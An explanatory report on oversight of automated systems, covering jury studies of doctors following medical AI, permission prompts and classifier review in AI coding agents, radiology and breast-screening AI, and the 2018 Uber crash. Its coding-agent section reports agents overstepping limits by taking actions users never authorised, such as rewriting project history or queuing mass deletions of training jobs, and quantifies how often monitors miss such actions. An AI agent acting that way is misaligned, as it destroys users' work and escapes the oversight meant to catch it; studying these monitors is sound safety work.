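The radiology experiments concern AI used for detection, while *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) examines AI that recommends a treatment. The researchers recruited a representative sample of American adults and analysed answers from 1,356 of them. In the story, an AI that the hospital routinely uses recommends a chemotherapy dose to a doctor treating ovarian cancer. The dose is either the standard one or five times as high. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient comes to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

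Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a malpractice case, whereas in American courts a jury decides. Higher ratings in the table mean participants thought the decision was more reasonable.

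| What the doctor did | American adults, 2020 | American adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the high dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the high dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

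(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.)

In the 2020 data, agreeing with the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whether or not the AI had advised it. People therefore seem to have counted both factors and added them together. The ratings in each group clustered around a single peak, so Tobia and colleagues reject the idea that the averages combine some people who care only about the AI's advice with others who care only about standard treatment.

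Jurors rated doctors who rejected an AI's unusual advice in favour of standard treatment no more favourably than doctors who followed it, and in 2020 slightly less favourably. This suggests that malpractice law would not discourage doctors from following such advice, contrary to legal scholars' warnings.

Tacconelli and colleagues regard their American results as a replication, and the order of the four ratings is the same. But agreeing with the AI improved ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third of the 2020 effect. American attitudes to AI may have changed in three years. The researchers had also reworded the question and asked participants to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit, and either change could have reduced the effect. Averaged over the two doses, agreement improved ratings by about 0.2 points among the German public and 0.5 among the German doctors, who were also more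 lenient overall.

Both teams describe agreement with the AI as protecting the doctor. Their experiments can't distinguish protection for agreeing from a penalty for disagreeing, because every doctor in their scenarios had an AI. Bernstein and colleagues included a radiologist without one, and their results point mainly to a penalty. Radiologists who disagreed with a correct AI fared worse with jurors than those with no AI. Those who agreed with a mistaken AI fared about the same as those with no AI, unless jurors learned how rarely the AI was wrong when it flagged nothing. Detection and treatment may differ, but a hospital should hesitate to tell its doctors that following an AI will protect them.

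People judged doctors more harshly for overriding good AI advice than for following bad AI advice, even though both harmed the patient. This gives an operator whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes a perverse incentive to follow its advice. An override that saves a patient does not lead to a lawsuit, so jurors never credit the doctor for it.

### From vignettes to trials

Participants in these experiments read a short story and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and then argue with one another. Tobia and colleagues point out that one side's expert would probably defend taking the AI's advice and the other's would attack it. Bernstein's experiments presented the error rate as a fact, but experts at a trial could dispute it, since a false discovery rate from one hospital may be wrong for another where the illness is rarer.

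The researchers also excluded many people who hadn't paid attention, which a court can't do as easily with jurors. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of those who finished their survey, mostly for failing questions about the story, but got similar results when they included them. Tacconelli and colleagues analysed answers from only about half of the Americans who took part.

Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but the experiments are still relevant to them because what each side expects a jury to decide affects how much it will offer or accept. According to Penn State's account, settlements usually stay out of the public record and trials take years, so hypothetical cases are among the few ways to study the question now.

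Because the patient is harmed in every story, the results cannot show whether using AI raises or lowers an operator's overall risk. Suppose that every missed brain bleed led to a lawsuit and that real juries decided as Bernstein's participants did. Radiologists without AI would lose 56.3% of these cases. With AI, they might lose as many as 72.9% if the AI had flagged every bleed they still missed and jurors heard no error rates. But they would lose fewer cases in total if the AI reduced the number of missed bleeds by more than about 23%.

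## Permission prompts in AI coding tools

A coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks by reading and editing files and running commands on the developer's computer. Some commands can destroy work or send private data elsewhere, so the tool pauses before certain actions and asks the developer to allow or refuse. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked permission by default before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

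A prompt like this is an alarm with a very low threshold. It appears for every action of a given type, however harmless, so it misses few dangerous actions but is nearly always a false alarm. The developer types fewer commands but has to judge a stream of them, like the officer at the baggage scanner. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a developer complains of having to click something every ten seconds, which cancels out the time saved.

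The prompts also give developers little information on which to base a decision. Most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

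### How often developers approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether developers review commands carefully. If 97% of commands are safe and useful, a developer who studies every command will approve 97% of them. Developers may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

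Better evidence comes from what users do to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

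Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission prompts. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

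Users who skip permission prompts can still oversee the agent. The Decoder, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reported that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without prompts in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grows with experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Resilient Cyber. They had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That works for mistakes they can undo, but they may step in too late to prevent an irreversible one, such as deleting a database.

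### A check in two stages

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code, in which a second model decides whether an action may run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the second model, a classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

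The classifier's first stage quickly allows or blocks each action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, a second stage reasons about the same information and can reverse the block. Because the second stage reviews only blocked actions, it can remove wrongful blocks but can't catch anything the first stage missed.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The lower half of the table shows what would happen if there were one overreaching action for every 1,000 ordinary ones, a ratio assumed only for illustration.

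| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| **Per 10,000 ordinary and 10 overreaching actions** | | |
| Wrongful blocks | 850 | 40 |
| Overreaching actions stopped | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1% | 17% |
| Allowed actions that overreach | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 5,900 |

On these numbers, the second stage avoids 810 wrongful blocks but allows one more miss. The first stage alone would be better if a miss does more than about 800 times the harm of a wrongful block. A wrongful block usually does very little harm, since the agent gets the reason and tries another way without disturbing anyone. A miss could wipe out a production database, so using the first stage alone looks attractive.

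But wrongful blocks can also bring back permission prompts, because Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. With the first stage alone, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. Developers who had switched to auto mode to avoid prompts would soon see them again, and some would presumably turn the checks off altogether. If those users then ran with no check at all, the first stage alone would have to keep at least 89% of users to stop as many overreaching actions as the two-stage check would if everyone kept it.

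The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 cases. Seventeen per cent is about nine cases, and the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that miss rates also vary greatly with the test set and with how clearly the request states its limits.

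In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considered auto mode a large improvement for people who were skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action.

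### The study of 1,053 testers

By August, Anthropic had evidence that few people review permission prompts carefully. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands.

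The testers refused 143 of them, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Asking the testers to review every command, in addition to using the classifier, would have stopped only six more commands. The testers refused 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

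Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The simulator students also checked less with practice. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided when each planted prompt would appear, so part of the decline could come from differences between testers, since those who reach 50 prompts may be the ones who click faster.

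Fatigue can't be the main explanation, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Fewer prompts might therefore have helped only a little.

Anthropic's other evidence came from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, says he leaves auto mode whenever he works on production infrastructure (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). If many people do the same, serious accidents will be more common in manual sessions, however well users review the tool's actions.

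Anthropic investigated whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts" and concluded that it was. From 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. By 12 November, the same default applied to interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

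The change also suits developers who want to work faster. Vorwerck reports that Claude now runs nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic says people using auto mode on business plans complete about 25% more pull requests, though keen users may have been both more productive and quicker to adopt it.

### How far the test resembles real work

The testers had no projects of their own at risk. A developer whose customers' data could be lost may read a deletion command more carefully. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But to match the classifier, developers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

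Each session in the study had only one dangerous prompt. That is a fair test, since such prompts are probably even rarer in ordinary work, but it limits how widely the 13.6% applies, because people can do much better when there is more to find. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge, went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones and only about 6% of those the task required.

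Another group in Yan's experiment saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged for review. These included all seven overreaching actions, and the group blocked 53.9% of those seven. Removing most of the false alarms therefore didn't make people more likely to refuse the overreaching actions, although some participants may have wanted the extra help. Rarity is only one possible reason for the gap between the two studies, because Yan's participants also faced far fewer prompts than many of Anthropic's testers and had just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do.

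More seriously, Anthropic's August post doesn't give the false-block rate, the share of harmless commands that the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. This matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100% on the planted ones. The 0.4% rate from March makes indiscriminate blocking unlikely, but it comes from a different test, with Anthropic's own employees and an earlier version of the system. Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, but that includes correct blocks as well as mistakes.

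The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous", while real overreach tends to look like a sensible next step. The classifier caught 83% of the 52 real cases in March, but nobody has reported how many of the 52 an ordinary developer would have approved.

The study is therefore strong evidence that the classifier protects people better than inattentive clicking does. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that conclusion but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. To compare the classifier with careful reviewers, a study would need participants who had a reason to be careful.

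### Figures from OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach. It needs approval only to go outside. In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, OpenAI breaks down 10,000 typical actions by its employees' agents:

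- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven.
- After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after three it stopped to ask the user.

The sandbox resolves 93% of actions before anyone has to judge them. The reviewer then cuts interruptions from 720 to three.

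In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer also approved 99.1%. The remaining 0.9% were not necessarily all false blocks, because users may have approved some requests they shouldn't have. The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", so the habit is not limited to Anthropic's customers.

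Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has also made automated review the default for new users. The company reports in Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. When a user complained on Cursor's forum that automated review should never be pre-selected, a staff member replied that it was safer for most people, who "simply click Run on every command" (*Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*).

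These block rates can't be used to rank the products because each has a different denominator. Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of harmless actions, OpenAI's seven in 720 is a share of requests to leave the sandbox, and Cursor's 4% is a share of the actions that its other rules had not already decided. A company could lower its rate just by sending more harmless actions to the classifier.

### The developer's remaining responsibility

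Before auto mode became the default, Anthropic told users in its documentation that they were "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". Anthropic kept that duty in the documentation afterwards, although most commands in auto mode never reach the user for approval. The developer still has the role responsibility but takes no part in deciding on the commands that the classifier allows. Anthropic chose how many misses to accept, so it has a larger share of the responsibility for any harm that a miss causes.

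Developers still decide which work to hand over. Anthropic recommends that they personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and Kunsman does so by checking each action. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual approval when the agent comments on a colleague's work.

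This advice is harder to follow when a routine session turns into a high-stakes one. In one case at Anthropic, an agent in a long session tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand groups of containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier intervened, but if it had missed the commands, the developer would not have been asked to approve them. Users can guard against some of these cases with a rule that always triggers a prompt for a named command, even in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

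Switching back to manual approval doesn't restore careful review either. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw in this kind of prompt. Switching back protects a production system only if the developer reads the commands much more closely than the testers did.

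## AI in radiology and hospital wards

Unlike developers who turn on auto mode and stop reviewing most of their agent's commands, radiologists who get an AI detector usually still read every scan, so its alarms add to their work. The detector may be worth the extra work if it catches something they would have missed or moves an urgent case up the queue. But it saves much reading only if the hospital lets someone skip a reading, as some breast-screening programmes now do.

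### A brain-bleed detector in daily use

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has a national teleradiology service, whose radiologists read scans sent from hospitals elsewhere. The service introduced CINA, a commercial AI tool that marks suspected bleeding on CT scans of the head. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) compares the tool's output with the radiologists' reports on 61,704 scans from January 2023 to February 2024. The tool returned an error on about 5% of them. These are the results for the rest:

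| | Radiologist reported a bleed | Radiologist reported no bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raised an alarm | 1,192 | 4,464 | 5,656 |
| AI stayed silent | 384 | 52,281 | 52,665 |
| Total | 1,576 | 56,745 | 58,321 |

The tool flagged 75.6% of the scans that showed a bleed (the hit rate) and 7.9% of those that did not (the false alarm rate). Only 2.7% of the scans showed a bleed, so 21% of the alarms were correct. The tool's accuracy was 91.7%, but a tool that never raised an alarm would have scored 97.3%.

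This comes to about 13 alarms a day across the whole service, and 4.7 flagged scans for each bleed. *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study's data, lists image artefacts, calcium deposits, strokes without bleeding and the after-effects of surgery among the causes of false alarms.

The main reason to use the AI is to catch bleeds that radiologists would otherwise miss, but the study can't show how many there were because it treated the radiologists' reports as the correct answers. If an alarm made a radiologist look again and find a bleed, the study counted it as an ordinary hit, and if both the radiologist and the AI missed a bleed, the study counted the AI's silence as correct.

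### What the radiologists thought of it

Two of the same researchers later surveyed radiologists who used the tool. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports answers from 65 people, 23 of them specialists in brain imaging.

| Statement | Share who agreed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
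| False alarms are rare enough to be acceptable | 18.5% | 11–30% |
| The AI has made me faster at reading head scans | 10.8% | 5–21% |
| The extra time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 33.8% | 24–46% |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 32.3% | 22–44% |
| I trust the AI when it disagrees with my first impression | 3.1% | 1–11% |
| The AI has improved the care our patients receive | 20.0% | 12–31% |
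| I would recommend that we keep using it | 29.2% | 20–41% |

The radiologists seem to have underestimated how well the tool found bleeds. Only 32% agreed that it correctly identified most of them, although it had flagged three-quarters of the bleeds in the earlier study. Their distrust of its alarms was more reasonable, since about one in five was correct overall. That share must be lower among alarms on scans where a competent radiologist has already seen no bleed.

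The number of false alarms doesn't fully explain the dissatisfaction. In the earlier study, the service had about 10 or 11 false alarms a day. If the volume was similar at the time of the survey, each of the at least 65 radiologists would have seen, on average, at most one every six days. Radiologists may find an alarm irritating if it is usually wrong, even when it is infrequent.

False alarms were also the most common complaint in the written comments, with 22 mentions. Thirteen comments described the tool as having little value or asked for its removal, and seven were about results that came late or not at all. Only four mentioned missed bleeds, even though the tool had missed 384 in 14 months. A false alarm takes time to dismiss, but a radiologist who finds a bleed that the AI missed is no worse off than without the AI.

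The survey is unusual because it covers workload, blame and adoption in one group of people using one real product. Most evidence on blame comes from people reading stories, and most evidence on workload comes from students in simulators. In a working radiology service, blame and workload can affect each other. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) reports that some radiologists who disagree with an AI's alarm now explain why in their reports, which slows them down. Fear of blame therefore makes false alarms take longer to deal with. One radiologist in the survey worried that the AI "could potentially 'frame' me". The mock jurors' treatment of radiologists who overrode correct alarms suggests this fear has some basis.

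Del Gaizo and colleagues don't report how individuals' answers to different questions were related. The 21 people who felt legally vulnerable and the 22 who thought the false alarms outweighed the benefits could be mostly the same people or entirely different ones. The survey therefore can't show that workload or fear of blame makes radiologists want to drop a tool.

The paper also doesn't report how many radiologists received the survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The statement about false alarms presupposes that they take extra time. The 70.8% not counted in the 29.2% include people who chose "neutral", so not all of them wanted the tool gone. The 6% who said they looked less carefully when the AI found nothing is probably a minimum, because few radiologists would readily admit to careless reading.

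### A stroke detector that seemed inaccurate

In September 2021, an American hospital's emergency department used an AI tool to detect blocked arteries in patients with suspected strokes. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool performed as advertised, but radiologists thought it was inaccurate and the hospital stopped using it.

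Over 27 days in one emergency department, 48 patients had the relevant scan and two had a blocked artery. The tool found both, and its specificity was 92%. But 67% of its alarms were false, which implies that four of six alarms were wrong. The manufacturer had reported that 95–98% of alarms were correct, in test sets where 45–62% of patients had a blockage, compared with about 4% in this department. If blockages had been as common there as in the test sets, 91–95% of alarms would have been correct at the error rates measured in the hospital, so the difference in how common blockages were explains nearly all of the gap.

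Scaringi and colleagues call this the "accuracy paradox" and attribute it to a cognitive bias. That seems a little unfair to the radiologists, who correctly noticed that two out of three of the tool's alarms were wrong. Their mistake, if they made one, was to conclude that the tool was broken or had no value. Its value depends on how often it would have found a blockage that they would have missed or found later, and two cases are far too few to tell. They are also too few to establish the hit rate, since a tool that finds only half of all blockages has a one-in-four chance of finding both.

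The paper recommends giving radiologists performance figures based on a disease rate like the one in their own practice. This should at least keep the number of false alarms from surprising them. A radiologist who expects two in three alarms to be false has no reason to take that rate as a sign that the tool is malfunctioning. But a hospital that saw the same figures might decide not to buy the tool, and nobody has tested whether providing them would have kept this tool in use.

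The stroke detector produced about one false alarm a week, which added little work. Operators can reject a system because its alarms are usually wrong, even when checking them takes little time in total.

### Warnings on the ward

AI alarms on a hospital ward create more work than AI alarms on a scan, because a radiologist was going to read the scan anyway. When a ward system warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, somebody has to leave another patient to check. These systems also tend to reassess the same patients repeatedly, so each patient has many chances to set off a false alarm.

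Suppose a system scores each of 400 patients once an hour, raises a false alarm on 1% of the scores, and detects three of the four patients who start to deteriorate each day. Staff would get about 99 alarms a day and check 33 patients for each true case. At ten minutes a check, that is more than 16 hours of work a day, even though the developer could truthfully advertise a specificity of 99%. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of alarms per day, because it is hard to estimate the workload from the specificity per score without knowing how often the system scores each patient.

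Staff also need to know what to do about an alarm. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, advises that a tool that only "predicts deterioration" isn't ready for use. Its output should lead to a particular action, such as reassessing the patient, ordering a test or moving the patient to another unit. Otherwise, a nurse can check a patient, find nothing obviously wrong and still not know whether the alarm was false.

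### Breast screening with fewer readings

AI has clearly reduced reading work in breast screening, where cancers are even rarer than bleeds on the veterans' head scans. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with low scores, and two read those with high scores.

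The number of readings comes from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). The cancer data come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), and from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
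|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Readings per woman | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. They recalled about 8% more women for further tests, a difference that could be due to chance, and a larger share of the recalled women had cancer.

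The saving came from removing the second reading for most women. The trial counted readings, not hours, so it doesn't show that AI made any single reading faster. But the remaining readings would have had to take 79% longer on average to cancel out the saving.

The workflow takes advantage of the low base rate of cancer, which leaves very few cancers among the mammograms with low scores. The Swedish programme used those scores to decide which mammograms needed only one radiologist. The veterans' service had a tool that was right about 99.3% of the scans it didn't flag, but each scan already had only one reading. Removing that reading would have been unsafe, because the other 0.7% amounted to 384 bleeds.

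Removing a second reading could have led radiologists to miss more cancers, so the trial mainly tested whether more women in the AI group would develop cancer between screenings. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, which ecancer presents as a reduction due to AI. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result is good evidence that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but weak evidence that it was better.

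Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found in that time. Early detection may have helped many of these women, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Of the extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, although about half of those were high-grade. Later screening rounds should help show how much the women benefited.

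Other programmes have also saved reading time, but with different effects on recalls. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives results from Denmark's national programme. A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* tested a workflow in which no radiologist reads the mammograms that the AI classes as low-risk.

| | Reading workload | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
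| Sweden (MASAI) | −44% | +8% (uncertain) | +29% |
| Denmark | −34% | −21% | +17% |
| No human reading of low-risk mammograms | −64% | +15% | +15% |

A programme manager should count recalls as work too, since each one means another appointment, more tests and worry for the woman. In the last study, recalls rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed stable with three-dimensional mammography.

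AI can also add work to breast screening by design. In the British GEMINI study, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI flagged her mammogram, two or three senior readers reviewed it, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. A hospital might reasonably choose this arrangement to find more cancers, but it is unlikely to save reading time.

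The workload savings also depend on the threshold at each site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated replacing the second reader with Google's AI at five British screening services and estimated a 32% cut in reading time. When the system ran on new mammograms at 12 sites, without affecting care, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed recalibration.

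### Time saved in surveys, records and trials

Only seven of the 65 teleradiologists said that the brain-bleed detector had made them faster, and the service's records show no sign of faster reading. Scans with no bleed took an average of 8 minutes 25 seconds to read before the tool was introduced. Afterwards, they took 8 minutes 38 seconds when the AI raised no alarm and 9 minutes 40 seconds when it raised a false one.

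The AI may not have caused all of that extra minute, because an artefact or a surgical scar can slow a radiologist down with or without an alarm. Even if it did, the false alarms added about 77 hours of reading over 14 months, or 11 minutes a day across the service. Scans without a bleed took an average of 18 seconds longer to read than before, or about 40 minutes a day in total, but staff or equipment could also have changed between the two periods.

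These delays are small, yet a third of the radiologists thought the time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits, perhaps partly because they saw little benefit. The records also cover only the time spent reading a scan. They leave out the calls from colleagues about doubtful alarms that some respondents complained about, and probably much of the disruption when an AI result arrives after the radiologist has finished the report.

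*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, found no time saving from brain-bleed AI either. Reports on scans with a bleed took an average of 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 minutes with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. If reading a scan with a bleed took around 14 minutes, as it did in the veterans' service, most of the delay came from something other than reading. Radiologists using the AI were also slightly more likely to report a bleed that wasn't there (0.7% of scans without a bleed, compared with 0.2%).

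Parikh and Lexa describe a systematic review of 48 studies of AI and efficiency in medical imaging. About two-thirds of the studies that measured time reported a saving, which is more favourable than the results above. However, three meta-analyses, covering 12 comparable studies, found no significant effect. More than half of the 48 studies had declared or potential conflicts of interest.

The breast-screening results don't contradict this, because they concern how many readings a programme needs, whereas most of the disappointing results concern how long a person takes to read a scan that still needs reading. A hospital that wants to know whether AI will save time should first ask which task its staff will stop doing.

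Even if AI saves radiologists time, it may not make their day easier. Gommers told ecancer that AI could free radiologists for other clinical tasks. That would help patients on a waiting list but leave the radiologists just as busy. If AI takes the easy scans, the remaining ones are harder on average. Parikh and Lexa warn that a day of only complex cases may be stressful, and that radiologists paid by the number of scans they read could lose income. They found two large surveys of AI and burnout, both from China. In one, burnout was slightly more common among radiologists who used AI (40.9%, compared with 38.6%). In the other, radiologists who had used AI for longer had less burnout, but neither survey can show cause and effect.

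### Keeping or dropping a tool

The people who buy these tools are often more enthusiastic than those who use them. In an American survey that Parikh and Lexa cite, 80% of the heads of academic radiology departments were optimistic about AI. They planned to introduce it mainly to improve quality and efficiency and to reduce burnout. Only a fifth of the teleradiologists thought their tool had improved care.

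Adoption has gone better where the organisation gains something it can measure. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening and that breast radiologists are in short supply. England is more cautious, and in November 2026 it launched a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *Real potential but not a quick fix* but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

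The teleradiologists also suggested changes that might make them want to keep their tool, including fewer false alarms, more precise marking of the suspected bleed and results that arrive on time. Some thought it would be more useful for deciding which scans to read first. An alarm could then help a patient even if the radiologist would have found the bleed without it, by getting the scan read sooner. The *American Journal of Roentgenology* study tested AI for this purpose and found that reports were no faster, so a hospital would need to check whether the tool shortens its own reporting times.

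Many hospitals may not have the records to check how accurate their AI is. In *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology*, a European survey from 2022, about three-quarters of the 185 radiologists who had used AI to help interpret scans considered its findings reliable. But only 34% said anyone regularly checked its accuracy against radiologists' diagnoses, and fewer than half said anyone recorded disagreements between the AI and the radiologists.

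## Crash investigations and court verdicts

A self-driving test car logs almost everything, whereas many hospitals keep no record of disagreements between radiologists and an AI. After a fatal crash, investigators can use the logs to establish what the system detected, when it alerted the operator and where the operator was looking. Prosecutors and juries can use this evidence to decide who should be held responsible for the death.

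### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat as the safety driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

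| Seconds before impact | What happened | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down towards the centre console | 44 |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead, and classified her as a vehicle | 44.3 |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | It reclassified her repeatedly, as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle | about 45 |
| 1.5 | It detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it | 43.8 |
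| 1.2 | It predicted a collision and began a one-second delay, without alerting Vasquez | 43.2 |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked back at the road | about 43 |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the system planned to slow down gradually | 40.5 |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the steering wheel | 39.0 |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's safety drivers told investigators they routinely encountered people doing so.

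### How concern about false alarms delayed the brakes

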